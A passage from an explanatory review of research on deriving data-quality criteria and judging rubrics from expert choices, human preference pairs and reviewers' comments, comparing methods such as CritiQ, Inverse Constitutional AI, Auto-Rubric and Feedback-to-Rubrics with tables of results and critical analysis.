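The worker also judged the test pairs with each of the four QuRating criteria:

| Criterion | Code | Mathematics | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educational value | 85.39 | 68.57 | 84.33 | 79.43 |
| Required expertise | 79.21 | 52.86 | 84.33 | 72.13 |
| Facts and trivia | 76.40 | 44.29 | 84.33 | 68.34 |
| Writing style | 73.03 | 52.86 | 59.70 | 61.86 |

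Of the four single criteria, only educational value did better on average than no criterion. The comparison favours CritiQ, however, because CritiQ uses a vote among about 20 criteria, fitted to these experts' choices, while each of the four was tested alone and was meant for text of all kinds. Combining the four in a vote would have been fairer. Three of the logic scores are identical, at 113 of 134 pairs, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

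Educational value ranks first and writing style last here, as they did when Wettig and colleagues trained models on the selected texts. This suggests that the experts' choices are related to usefulness for training, though four criteria are too few to establish it.

### From criteria to trained models

Having a large model vote on every document would take too much compute, so the worker labelled 25,000 pairs in each domain. A 1.5-billion-parameter model then learned from these labels to score single texts, in the same way as the QuRating scorer. It agreed with the experts on 90.0% of the test pairs, compared with 87.3% for the votes it learned from.

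Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the criteria generalise well. Another likely reason for the improvement is that training on thousands of labels averages out the worker's random mistakes. A scorer trained on the worker's judgements without criteria might improve similarly, but the study does not test one.

The researchers then continued training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on text chosen with the scorer, or on the same amount of text sampled at random from the same source. They used 10 billion tokens for code and for logic, and 3 billion for mathematics. These are the average test scores in percent:

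| Tests | Before further training | Random text | Selected text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 38.80 | 44.16 | 53.88 |
| Code, stricter checks | 32.38 | 36.87 | 40.98 |
| Mathematics | 22.70 | 22.19 | 26.04 |
| Logic | 32.66 | 30.06 | 34.36 |

Text selected with CritiQ's criteria gave better results than random text in every domain. Part of the gain in logic arises because training on random text made the model worse than before. The experiment doesn't show that CritiQ's criteria select better training data than fixed criteria, because it compared the selected text only with random text.

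These training results still matter because agreement with experts is not enough to show that a criterion selects useful data. For *DataComp-LM* (2024), 16 graduate students and professors in AI judged whether documents were suitable for training a language model. Filters that agreed more closely with their judgments did not produce better models. The experts in CritiQ worked in narrower domains with detailed guidelines, which may be why their choices were more useful.

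### The experts and their guidelines

For each domain, the experts were three of the paper's authors. They judged each test pair independently, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which all three agreed. Accuracy would probably be lower on ordinary pairs, which include pairs that experts disagree on. The mathematics test has only 70 pairs, so the full method's 84.6% has a 95% margin of error of about 8 or 9 points. The paper reports 193 pairs for the code test, but the percentages fit a total of 178.

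The guidelines list eleven expert criteria for code, five for mathematics and three for logic. Guo and colleagues did not measure how many of these the extracted criteria recovered. Recall would be more informative here than in most studies, because the experts had the guidelines in front of them when they made their choices. But the experts were also told to follow their own preferences, so an extracted criterion could be correct even if it is missing from the guidelines.

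Another simple baseline would be to give the guidelines directly to the worker. If the worker then agreed with the experts 87% of the time, the thirty comparisons would have added nothing to what the experts had already written down. If agreement were much lower, the comparisons would have captured something the guidelines left out. Without this baseline, the results don't show whether CritiQ can replace expert-written criteria or only recover them.

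### Newer methods without expert comparisons

Some researchers have tried to extract criteria without any human choices. In *DataMan*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 explain what was unusual about documents with very high or very low perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a model to predict. After several revisions, they had 14 criteria, including accuracy, coherence, creativity and an overall score. Models trained on text selected with these criteria did 0.4% to 4.3% better than one trained on text selected for educational value.

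Ratings on these criteria correlate only weakly with perplexity, which the researchers see as a sign that the criteria are new. But the examples differed from ordinary text in their perplexity, so the weak correlation could also mean that GPT-4 listed general ideas about quality that had little to do with the examples. Very predictable and very unpredictable texts may also both be poor, a relationship that a correlation would miss.

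Work from 2026 has mostly moved further from expert choices. In *Agentic Instruction Data Selection* (2026), a model writes a weighted rubric for each request and collection of data. *DataFoundry* (2026) selects from a fixed library of criteria, such as factual grounding and correct numbers. *DataPrep-Bench* (Liang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines quality as usefulness for training and evaluates scoring methods by how well they predict the trained model's performance.

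*Data Darwinism Part II* (Mi, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses a loop similar to CritiQ's, with a model as the judge. For each of eight kinds of academic web text, one model lists faults in sampled documents, another writes cleaning rules, and a third applies them. The judge rates the cleaned documents from 1 to 10, and its comments guide the next version of the rules. After 30 rounds, the researchers cleaned the full collection with the highest-rated rules. A model trained on the result averaged 44.1% on 18 tests, compared with 41.2% for text cleaned with lower-rated rules and 40.2% for uncleaned text.

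Four multiple-choice tests, on general, everyday and medical knowledge, account for 3.5 of the 4 points gained over uncleaned text. On the other 14 tests, the lower-rated rules averaged 45.2% and the highest-rated ones 44.9%, so the evidence that the judge can identify better rules depends on those four multiple-choice tests. The model trained on uncleaned text scored close to guessing on these four, so some of the gain may come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions.

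*AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses training results instead of a judge. A language model writes a program that selects documents by properties such as length, repetition and perplexity. The researchers train small models on the selected documents and give the results to the language model, which revises its program. The best score on held-out text from one of these programs was 0.9475 bits per byte, where lower is better. Random selection scored 0.9484, and three methods designed by people scored worse, from 0.9550 to 0.9954. The held-out text came from the same collection as the training documents, which favours random selection. The advantage over random selection disappeared for the largest models, and the gains on downstream tests were not statistically significant.

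Training small models is a more direct test of data's usefulness than asking experts, but researchers disagree about how far to trust it. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that small models give reliable estimates of data quality. Mi and colleagues found that differences between cleaning rules often appear only after training on hundreds of billions of tokens, and that the early ranking of the rules can be the reverse of the final one.

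## Principles drawn from preference pairs

Chatbot developers collect people's choices between two answers to the same request. Each record shows which answer a person preferred but not why. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) compress such choices into a short list of criteria. They test a list by giving it to a model and counting how often the model prefers the same answers as the people did. That share is the list's reconstruction accuracy, and guessing would give 50%.

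This measure doesn't use an expert list, so loose matching can't inflate the score. But a model that has already learned which answers people tend to like can score well even with a useless list.

### From pairs to a short list

In Constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles (the "constitution") and a model judges answers by it. Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) derives such a list from existing judgements in five steps.

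First, a model reads one pair at a time, with the preferred answer marked, and proposes criteria that might explain the choice. Each criterion has at most ten words and begins with "Select the response that". Findeis and colleagues used two prompts because a single prompt rarely produced both good and bad traits. In one, they asked why the annotator chose the preferred answer. In the other, they told the model that the annotator was looking for bad answers and asked for criteria that name a bad trait.

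Many pairs lead to nearly the same criterion, so in the second step a program groups the criteria by embedding similarity. In the third step, it picks one criterion at random from each group.

In the fourth step, the model applies each remaining criterion to every pair and votes for one of the answers, or for neither if the criterion doesn't apply. The program then drops criteria that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, ranks the rest by correct votes minus wrong votes, and usually keeps the top five. A criterion that gets 15 of 20 pairs right scores 10, the same as one that gets all 10 of its pairs right. This ranking favours common traits far more than DSAI's prominence does.

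Reconstruction accuracy is measured using a judge, also a language model, that receives the list of criteria and a pair of answers. The judge is prompted to follow the criteria if they apply and to choose an answer at random otherwise.

### Cats, colours and ice cream

Findeis and colleagues first planted the rules themselves. They made three sets of 30 pairs, with ten pairs for each of three rules. The rules for the first set were arbitrary: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. For the second set, the better answer was truthful, helpful or polite. The third set contained the same pairs as the second with every choice reversed. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the lists and applied them, with these average results over six runs:

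| Planted rules | Judge without a list | Judge with the extracted list |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Truthful, helpful, polite | 100% | 92.2% |
| Untruthful, unhelpful, impolite | 0% | 84.4% |

The criteria extracted from these preference pairs followed the data. A model can't get a preference for stories about cats from prior knowledge, yet that criterion is on all three printed lists for the arbitrary rules. When the choices were reversed, the lists recommended answers that lack enthusiasm, contain inaccurate information or get the US capital wrong. GPT-4o did not follow the labels in this way when it saw 600 bad slogans labelled as good.

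The scores may make the lists look more complete than they were. If a list captures two of the three rules and the judge guesses on the third, the judge should get 25 of 30 pairs right, or 83%. The researchers also tested the lists on the same 30 pairs they came from, so the scores don't measure how well the criteria work on new pairs.

One of the planted rules seems to be reversed in the paper. The stated rule is to prefer green, but the best list recommends answers about the colour blue, and it scored 96.7%. If the choices had favoured green, a judge following that list would have got all ten colour pairs wrong and scored at most 67%, so the choices probably favoured blue. A researcher who compared the list with the stated rule would have counted a correct criterion as an error.

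Much of the success with reversed choices came from the testing step. When the researchers kept random criteria instead of the best-scoring ones, accuracy on the reversed set fell from 84.4% to 31.1%. With a single neutral prompt instead of the usual two, it fell to 62.8% and varied widely between runs. The prompt about bad answers produced suitable candidate criteria, and the labels mainly helped to select among them, as in Liu, Yu and He's experiments. For the arbitrary rules, though, the model also needed the pairs to write the criteria, since it was unlikely to propose one about lemon ice cream without them.

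### Reversed human choices

The next test used AlpacaEval, a collection of human choices between answers to everyday requests. GPT-4o extracted lists from 65 pairs, and the judges applied them to 65 others:

| Choices | Judge | Without a list | With the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| As people made them | GPT-4o | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| Reversed | GPT-4o | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Reversed | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.9% | 39.5% |

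GPT-4o did slightly worse on the original choices with the list than without it, so an accuracy of 68.5% provides almost no evidence about whether the criteria are right.

The reversed choices give clearer evidence, because GPT-4o could only match them by following the list. However, GPT-4o may have taken little more from the list than an instruction to pick the worse answer. If the researchers had inverted GPT-4o's own choices, 72.3% would have matched, more than with the list. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few criteria opposed to a model's usual preferences may make it reverse all its choices, even on pairs the criteria don't cover. The best list for the reversed choices favors answers with nonsensical logic, but also answers that set out key points clearly and concisely, and a judge could ignore the second criterion and still do well.

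The result also depends heavily on the judge. GPT-3.5 Turbo barely changed its choices when given lists from GPT-4o. With the list that had worked best in extraction, GPT-4o reached 70.0% on the reversed choices, while Claude 3 Opus reached 58.9% and Claude 3 Haiku 59.7%.

The researchers also looked for differences between groups of people. An earlier study had found that people born in one region liked the model Mistral 7B more than others did. From 30 pairs in which these people preferred Mistral's answer, GPT-4o extracted lists of principles that favoured concise answers. Using these lists raised its accuracy on the same pairs from 58.3% to 77.2%, whereas using a list from another group lowered it to 50.0%. But every preferred answer came from Mistral, so the lists may describe how Mistral writes rather than why people preferred its answers.

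### One list, several ways to apply it

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the accuracy comes from the list itself. The team, which included two ICAI researchers, ran the method with six models on three collections of human choices (AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM), for 18 combinations. In each, the model extracted candidate criteria from the training pairs, and a program selected 30 of them.

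The researchers then applied each list to new pairs in several ways. In one, as in ICAI, a model judge read the whole list and chose an answer. In the others, the model voted on each criterion separately and a program combined the votes. The simplest program took the majority. Another used only the vote on the applicable criterion that had been most accurate in training. Two more learned from the training pairs how to combine the votes, one with a single decision tree and the other with many.

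The table gives average reconstruction accuracy on new pairs, for the original criteria and for a refined version:

| How the list was applied | Original criteria | Refined criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Most accurate applicable criterion | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| One decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |
| Many decision trees | 61.3% | 64.6% |

Using the same original criteria, the model judge and the majority vote chose the same answer on 73.4% of pairs. Two methods with these accuracies would agree on only 53% if their mistakes were unrelated, so their mistakes were related. On the other 26.6% of pairs, the choice depended on how the criteria were applied.

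A list of criteria doesn't settle conflicts between them. Suppose one criterion favours short answers and another favours specific examples, and the longer answer has the examples. A majority vote counts both criteria equally, while a model judge weighs them in a way the list doesn't specify and that may change from pair to pair.

The decision trees show that the method of combining votes also limits what a list can express. A tree checks one criterion at a time and branches on the result. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least

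$$2^{(d-1)/2}$$

endpoints to reproduce a majority vote among $d$ criteria exactly, for odd $d$. With 29 criteria, that is 16,384. A tree small enough for a person to read can therefore use only a few criteria for any one decision, which may be why the single tree did worst.

### What the judge supplies

The majority vote was right on 69.5% of training pairs but only 60.7% of new ones. The model judge's accuracy fell much less, from 66.4% to 64.5%. Part of this difference is expected, because the program had selected the criteria that made the majority vote most accurate in training. But the judge's small drop would also be expected if most of its accuracy came from its own preferences, which don't depend on the training pairs.

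A list that DeepSeek V3.1 extracted from AlpacaEval is an extreme case. The median criterion applied to about 2 of the 520 training pairs. At least half of the 30 criteria were right every time they applied in training, which is easy with so few pairs. On the 128 new pairs, more than half of the criteria never applied. The majority vote was right on 61.7% of these pairs and the model judge on 68.0%, an advantage that can hardly have come from criteria that didn't apply.

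Clifford and colleagues don't report the obvious baseline, a judge without a list of criteria, but the earlier ICAI experiments give a rough estimate of its score. In those experiments, GPT-4o without a list agreed with 66.2% of the original human choices on 324 AlpacaEval pairs. With 30 extracted criteria, Clifford and colleagues measured 64.1% agreement for GPT-4o on 128 pairs from the same collection, and 68.0% after refinement. The prompts and test pairs differ, and a sample of 128 has a margin of error of about 8 points, but these results give no sign that the list improved GPT-4o's choices.

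Refinement works much as it does in CritiQ, but the program also discards criteria that rarely apply. In most runs, the model rewrites criteria whose accuracy is between 55% and 65%. The original lists for AlpacaEval contain narrow criteria, such as a preference for more specific hashtags. The refined criteria tend to be broader and to include exceptions, such as a preference for concrete details unless the request asks for brevity.

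This raised the model judge's accuracy by one point, which is within the margin of error of about 2 points. The majority vote's accuracy rose by almost 4 points, and its agreement with the judge rose to 78.4%. The judge probably gained less because it had already filled the gaps in the original criteria, which a program that only counts votes can't do. An increase in the majority vote's accuracy is therefore better evidence that the list has improved than the same increase in a judge's accuracy.

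### Different readings of one criterion

Counting votes doesn't completely remove the model's influence, because a model still decides which answer satisfies each criterion. Clifford and colleagues had all six models vote on the same pairs with the same 60 criteria. When two models both considered a criterion applicable, they voted for the same answer 72.2% of the time, or 73.0% with refined criteria. When one model repeated the task, it voted for the same answer as before 80.5% of the time.

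So a model contradicts itself on nearly a fifth of its votes, even though the researchers set its randomness to zero. Using a different model adds about 8 points of disagreement. Part of that increase comes from GPT-5.4 nano, the weakest of the six models. Among the other five, agreement on the original criteria averages about 75%.

The company with several hundred slogans may therefore get different results from the same checklist if it switches models. Given the criterion "Uses clearer language", one model can favour a short slogan and another a more explicit one. To get consistent judgements, the company would have to keep the same list, model and method of combining votes.

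### Different lists, equal accuracy

DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-4o mini extracted very different lists of principles from PRISM, a collection of conversations that often concern values or controversial topics. DeepSeek's list favours answers that show understanding of the user's concern, stay in character and cover more areas of conflict. GPT-4o mini's list favours answers that invite the user to say more, suggest regular maintenance and give practical advice on cash flow. Each model then judged 400 new pairs using its own list, and DeepSeek was 65.7% accurate and GPT-4o mini 66.0%.

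This example shows that accuracy can't identify the right list, but it doesn't show how often such different lists tie, because Clifford and colleagues chose it for its close accuracies. Both lists contain items that apply to few conversations, and both judges could fall back on what they already knew about good answers.

The same problem can arise even if the judge follows the list exactly. If longer answers usually contain more examples, "is longer" and "gives more examples" will predict nearly the same choices. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several lists may explain the data equally well and that their method can't show which criteria the annotators used.

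One of the paper's own criteria had GPT-4o mini vote for whichever answer "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It applied to 97% of pairs from both Chatbot Arena and PRISM, and it matched about 57% of people's choices. Few people would say they liked an answer because it was too long, but the people choosing may have valued the extra detail or assumed that a longer answer was more thorough. The criterion is still useful as a warning that a model trained on these choices may learn to write too much.

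To find out whether people choose answers because of their length, a researcher would have to change an answer's length while keeping its content the same, and then ask people to choose again. Predicting choices on existing pairs more accurately can't answer that question.

### Checking each criterion against its own pair

In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) check criteria earlier in the process. In their method, Auto-Rubric, a model writes criteria for one pair and then uses them to judge that pair. If it picks the wrong answer, it revises the criteria and tries again, up to ten times. Criteria that lead it to the right answer go into a pool.

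On human choices from the HelpSteer3 collection, the model judged 86.1% of pairs correctly in the early attempts and 95.8% by the end. But this check is easy to pass. If the model would have picked the preferred answer anyway, almost any criterion that doesn't mislead it will pass, including "choose the more helpful answer". Only pairs on which the model initially disagrees with the annotators test the criteria, and even on those the model can still pass by naming a detail that only the preferred answer contains.

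The next step compresses the pool by selecting criteria with different meanings. A program turns each criterion into an embedding and measures the diversity of a set $R$ by its coding rate:

$$C = \frac{1}{2}\log\det\left(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 |R|}E^\top E\right)$$

The columns of $E$ are the embeddings, $|R|$ is the number of criteria, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\varepsilon$ is a constant that Xie and colleagues set to 0.5. Suppose that every embedding has length 1. A single criterion then has a coding rate of 0.80. Adding a duplicate leaves the rate at 0.80, but adding a criterion with an unrelated meaning raises it to 1.10. Adding a duplicate of either criterion to this pair lowers the rate to 1.07. The program keeps adding the criterion that raises the rate most and stops when the gain becomes too small.

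Auto-Rubric does not use the labels in this selection. From the criteria that passed the check on their own pairs, it keeps ones that differ from one another, whereas ICAI keeps criteria that predict many choices. An unusual criterion that fits only one pair may even be more likely to be kept, because it resembles nothing else in the pool.

The process stopped after 70 pairs with about 60 criteria, which a model then organised under five headings. Xie and colleagues conclude that a small set of criteria governs human preferences. Another possible explanation is that the model has few phrases for explaining why one answer is better, so new criteria would soon resemble old ones however varied people's reasons were.

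Their main result is on RewardBench 2, which tests how well a judge identifies the better answer. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, scored 74.4% without criteria and 80.9% with them. A reward model based on Qwen3-8B, which its developers trained on 26 million pairs, scored 78.2%. The 80.9% is impressive for criteria drawn from 70 pairs, although Qwen3-8B judged each item ten times and used the majority. Another reward model from the same developers, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 86.5%.

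The comparison with ICAI is less clear. These are average scores in percent over four tests of judges:

| Judge | No criteria | Hand-written prompt | ICAI | Auto-Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.84 | 82.25 | 84.45 | 84.60 |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.95 | 82.91 | 85.55 | 84.57 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.47 | 82.92 | 83.54 | 86.26 |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.04 | 88.48 | 89.15 | 89.30 |
| GPT-4o | 75.33 | 77.90 | 76.21 | 79.30 |
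| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.33 | 87.77 | 87.75 | 88.85 |

Auto-Rubric scores about 3 points higher than ICAI with GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B as judges, though nearly all of the difference with Qwen3-32B comes from one of the four tests. With the other four judges, the two methods score within about a point of each other, and ICAI is ahead with Qwen3-14B. The hand-written prompt comes from an existing benchmark and required no preference pairs. With Qwen3-32B on RewardBench 2, it scored 83.2%, compared with 82.3% for Auto-Rubric.

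These scores don't show that the criteria came from the 70 pairs. The five headings are factual accuracy, compliance with the request, clarity, comprehensive coverage, and fidelity to the story or context. A model could easily write most of these without seeing any examples. Xie and colleagues also extracted criteria from choices that GPT-4 had made, and Qwen3-8B averaged 84.42% with those, almost the same as with the criteria from human choices. They see this as a sign that the method is robust, but the scores would also be similar if the model wrote much the same advice for any collection of ordinary preferences. Testing a list of equal length written without examples, or one extracted from reversed choices, would help decide between these explanations.

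*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies the approach to generated and edited images. It attributes the benefit to preferences that the judging model already has, which the criteria bring out. With the criteria, three models agreed with human choices 1.7 to 6.3 percentage points more often. Criteria can thus help a judge even if it learns nothing new from the examples.

### Contrasting the two answers first

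Liu, Yan and colleagues (*CDRRM*, 2026) try to keep generic advice out of the criteria by having a model examine both answers before it writes a rubric. The model assesses each answer on the relevant aspects, such as logic or safety, and supports its assessment with quotations from the request and the answer. It then writes a short rubric based on the differences between the two answers. The researchers keep the rubric only if a judge using it picks the preferred answer. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 3,000 such examples to write rubrics for new pairs.

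The same model without further training then acted as the judge. Over three tests, it averaged 76.4% without a rubric, 79.0% with rubrics from a generator trained on criteria that a model had written in one step, and 85.8% with CDRRM's rubrics. According to the researchers, the one-step rubrics did worse because they often reflect the model's general prior knowledge instead of the two answers being compared. In one of their examples, a judge without a rubric preferred a long summary that broke off mid-sentence. With CDRRM's rubric, which required a complete summary, the judge chose the shorter answer.

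Unlike a general list, these rubrics are specific to the answers being compared. But the generator reads both answers before it writes the criteria, so it may pick the better one first and then write criteria that favour it. Each rubric also explains only one decision and doesn't give a company a standard for judging future slogans.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues deleted one to three criteria at random from each rubric in an existing dataset and retrained a model on what remained. Its accuracy stayed within 0.42 points of the original 95.65%, which again shows how little accuracy can reveal about individual criteria.

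Some of CDRRM's gain may also come from making the judge look more carefully at the answers. With CDRRM's rubrics, Qwen3-8B scored 90.4% on RewardBench and 86.1% on RM-Bench, two of the three tests. Xie and colleagues gave the same model no criteria but let it reason before it answered, and it scored 92.9% and 86.9%.

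## Criteria drawn from reviewers' comments

A model that extracts criteria from people's choices between two answers has to guess their reasons, whereas a reviewer's comment on a passage usually gives the reason and marks the words that prompted it. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida and colleagues at Sakana AI had a model turn such comments into a rubric. The rubric helped most where the comments followed a scheme that a model was unlikely to guess, and much less where they applied well-known rules.

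One student in a computer science course planned to recruit 50 people from healthcare and 50 from education for a study. A reviewer commented that this was unrealistic for a bachelor's thesis. A low overall grade would not have shown that the sample size was the problem. *Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues, 2026) provides more than 2,000 comments of this kind on 55 drafts, an average of 41 per draft.

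Comments can also be quick to write. *AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2025) used comments on records of AI agents performing tasks such as browsing websites. Five of the authors wrote most of the comments, in less than five minutes each. A model split the comments into single points, linked each point to something the agent had done and grouped similar points into criteria. A point counted as covered if a judge applying the criteria reached the same verdict on the agent's behaviour. The best criteria covered 60% to 88% of the points, depending on the kind of agent, and coverage was only slightly lower on comments held back for testing.

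### Predicting comments to improve a rubric

In Yoshida and colleagues' method, a model first reads all the training comments and writes a rubric. For each criterion, it describes a problem that reviewers point out, when the criterion applies, and when another fits better. Its instructions are to summarize what the reviewers chose to say, not to set ideal standards, and to leave out concerns that the comments don't support. These instructions should keep textbook advice out of the rubric, but GPT-4o still wrote mostly textbook criteria when it received a similar instruction with the slogans.

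A model then receives a document, a passage that a reviewer highlighted, and the rubric. It predicts the reviewer's comment and names the criteria it used. A judge compares the prediction with the real comment, scores it from 0 to 10, and explains the score. Predictions score higher if they raise the same concern at the same level of detail and don't add unrelated criticism.

In the last step, a model revises the rubric. For every passage, it receives the real and predicted comments, the score, the judge's explanation and the criteria behind the prediction. If a criterion about vague wording keeps producing comments where the reviewer actually asked for a citation, the model can narrow that criterion and make the one about citations easier to select. The researchers ran ten rounds and kept the rubric that scored best on separate validation documents. The model decides what to do with individual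 criteria, and the validation scores are used only to choose between whole rubrics, whereas in CritiQ a program drops individual criteria that perform badly.

### Scores on nine tasks

Two of the tasks use comments that people wrote, on research proposals and on English learners' essays. The other seven use comments that a model wrote from existing rubrics. One of these is about medical chat answers, and six are about specialist documents from ExpertLongBench, a benchmark of expert writing tasks. The table gives the average score for predicted comments on new documents over five runs:

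| Task | No rubric | Three retrieved comments | First rubric | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research proposals | 3.00 | 3.05 | 3.21 | 3.42 |
| Essays | 7.98 | 8.39 | 8.54 | 8.71 |
| Medical chat | 6.62 | 7.08 | 6.72 | 7.31 |
| Biology | 0.56 | 2.30 | 2.66 | 2.75 |
| Chemistry | 1.76 | 3.12 | 3.42 | 3.73 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.18 | 4.76 | 7.13 | 7.43 |
| Education | 1.37 | 2.26 | 3.96 | 3.95 |
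| Health | 1.82 | 2.75 | 3.84 | 4.75 |
| Materials science | 1.79 | 2.06 | 2.43 | 2.31 |
| Average | 2.90 | 3.97 | 4.66 | 4.93 |

The first rubric, which came from reading the comments once and writing down what they had in common, accounts for 1.76 of the 2.03 points gained on average. Ten rounds of refinement added the other 0.27. When the refining model was given the same kinds of information as separate lists, without the link between each prediction and its criteria, the average was 4.78.

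The rubrics also scored higher than the retrieval baseline, which gave the model the three most similar training comments as examples. But this doesn't show that criteria work better than examples, because every criterion must include at least one real passage with its comment. The researchers print a refined rubric for research proposals, which has nine criteria and 20 such examples. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, removing the examples of good and bad behaviour from the criteria lowered coverage by up to 30%. Testing the rubrics without their examples would show how much the written criteria contribute by themselves.

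Yoshida and colleagues also did not test a rubric that a model wrote from the task description alone, so it isn't clear how much of the gain on the easier tasks required reviewers' comments.

### Familiar rules and unfamiliar schemes

The essay comments are only about prepositions. *Shared Task on Feedback Comment Generation for Language Learners* (Nagata, Hagiwara and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a learner who wrote "I agree it". The comment explains that "agree" is intransitive and therefore needs a preposition. Grammar books cover such rules, and the highlighted words, about six characters on average, almost reveal the problem. The model scored 7.98 without a rubric, which left little room for improvement. Two baseline systems from 2021, which had far less general knowledge of English, wrote appropriate comments for only 35% and 43% of the errors in a pilot test.

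In the cybersecurity task, the documents describe risks in records of what AI agents did. The reference rubric has six items:

- whether the agent's actions were safe
- the motivation behind the risk
- the action that triggered it
- the tool that brought the attacker closer to the goal
- the tool through which malicious instructions reached the agent
- the outcome

*ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) built this rubric by adding the two items about tools to an existing scheme. Its own prompt defines both kinds of tool because models might not understand the terms otherwise. Without a rubric, the model scored 1.18. It criticised other things in these documents, as a security expert who had never seen the scheme probably would. Three retrieved comments raised the score to 4.76, and the first rubric raised it to 7.13.

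The difference doesn't seem to depend on how specialised the subject is. On medical chat, which is specialised, the model scored 6.62 without a rubric, and the full method added only 0.69. The model already knew enough when the comments applied standards that are widely written about, but not when they followed a local convention, even one with only six items. An art director's private taste is more like the cybersecurity scheme than the rules for prepositions, so a company would gain most from comments that reflect that kind of taste.

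Cybersecurity is an extreme case, however, and accounts for a third of the total gain over the nine tasks. Without it, the average rises from 3.11 to 4.62. Part of the gain may come from the model learning how reviewers write comments instead of what they look for. The judge scores the level of detail, and a model given no comments has no information about how specific these reviewers tend to be.

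A complete rubric doesn't guarantee good predictions either. In biology, where the documents describe proteins, the judge gave the refined rubric full marks for covering the reference criteria, but the predicted comments scored only 2.75. The reference criteria include a protein's function and its location in the cell. A model may list both criteria and still fail to predict which one the reviewer found lacking in a particular sentence.

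### Comparison with the reference rubrics

For the six ExpertLongBench tasks, a judge compared the extracted rubrics with the reference rubrics. It rated recall and precision from 0 to 10:

| Task | Recall, first rubric | Recall, refined | Precision, first rubric | Precision, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 9.60 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Chemistry | 8.96 | 9.80 | 5.28 | 6.32 |
| Cybersecurity | 9.88 | 9.96 | 8.56 | 7.50 |
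| Education | 10.00 | 10.00 | 8.96 | 8.24 |
| Health | 3.00 | 6.80 | 7.40 | 7.24 |
| Materials science | 7.00 | 8.86 | 7.72 | 7.52 |
| Average | 8.07 | 9.24 | 7.99 | 7.80 |

The average harmonic mean of recall and precision rose from 7.69 to 8.31. More than half of the gain in recall comes from the health task, writing clinical notes. Its reference rubric has 29 items, compared with five or six in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and materials science, so the first rubric could omit many more items. The result also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.48 for the refined health rubric.

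High recall is less surprising here than it would be with comments from real reviewers, who repeat themselves, react to details and leave problems unmentioned. For these six tasks, Gemini 3 Flash wrote both the documents and the comments, and it based the comments on the reference rubrics. The extracting model therefore only had to recover a list of criteria from comments written to express them.

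The matching was also lenient, because the judge was prompted to ignore differences in wording and granularity if the underlying concern was the same. If the judge's input included the example comments inside each criterion, it could also have matched those comments with the reference items they came from.

Still, the comments probably supplied criteria that a model would not have written without them. When Ruan and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a checklist for describing molecules from the task description alone, it left out the conjugate acid and conjugate base, the forms of a molecule that have gained or lost a proton. These are two of the six reference items in chemistry, where the first rubric drawn from comments already scored 8.96 for recall. The comparison is indirect, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model, extracted the rubrics and might have produced the two items without the comments.

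### Revising documents with the rubrics

A rubric can also guide a model that edits a document. Yoshida and colleagues had a model write deliberately poor documents for the six ExpertLongBench tasks and revise them three times. On average, the revised documents satisfied 3.41 more reference items than the originals when the model had no rubric, 4.03 more with the first rubric and 4.30 more with the refined one.

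The model made about four fifths of the improvement without any rubric. The refined rubric added most in chemistry (4.73 items instead of 2.92) and health (8.07 instead of 6.29). It made no difference in education, where the gain was about 0.8 items in every condition.

The cybersecurity result is more surprising. The rubric raised the score for predicted comments by more than 6 points but added only 0.1 items to the revision, from 1.98 to 2.08. This may be because a writer can satisfy a criterion without knowing it exists. A fuller account of an incident will often mention the motive and the outcome, whereas a model predicting a comment must pick the one concern the reviewer raised. Low scores for predicted comments can therefore exaggerate how much a model needs to learn before it can do the work itself.

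### One model family throughout

In the main experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the rubrics, predicted the comments and judged the predictions. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the comments for the six ExpertLongBench tasks, so Gemini models produced almost everything in those tasks. Comments written by a Gemini model may be easier for another Gemini model to predict than comments written by a person. The researchers also did not check the judge's scores against human judgements.

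They did repeat three tasks (chemistry, education and health) with other models predicting the comments, while Gemini remained the judge:

| Model predicting the comments | No rubric | First rubric | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.65 | 3.74 | 4.14 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 2.16 | 3.61 | 3.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.12 | 3.49 | 3.52 |

The first rubric helped all three models considerably, so a preference for Gemini's own writing can't explain the whole effect. Ten rounds of revision added 0.40 points for Gemini, but only 0.08 for DeepSeek and 0.04 for GPT-5.4. So the evidence that comments yield a useful rubric is much stronger than the evidence that revision improves it.

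### Real comments on research proposals

The research proposal task is the closest of the nine to how an organisation would use the method, but its score rose only from 3.00 to 3.42. The standard deviations over the five runs were 0.57 and 0.30, so the gain could be due to chance. In addition, only one reviewer wrote the comments, and the model learned from only seven proposals and was tested on three.

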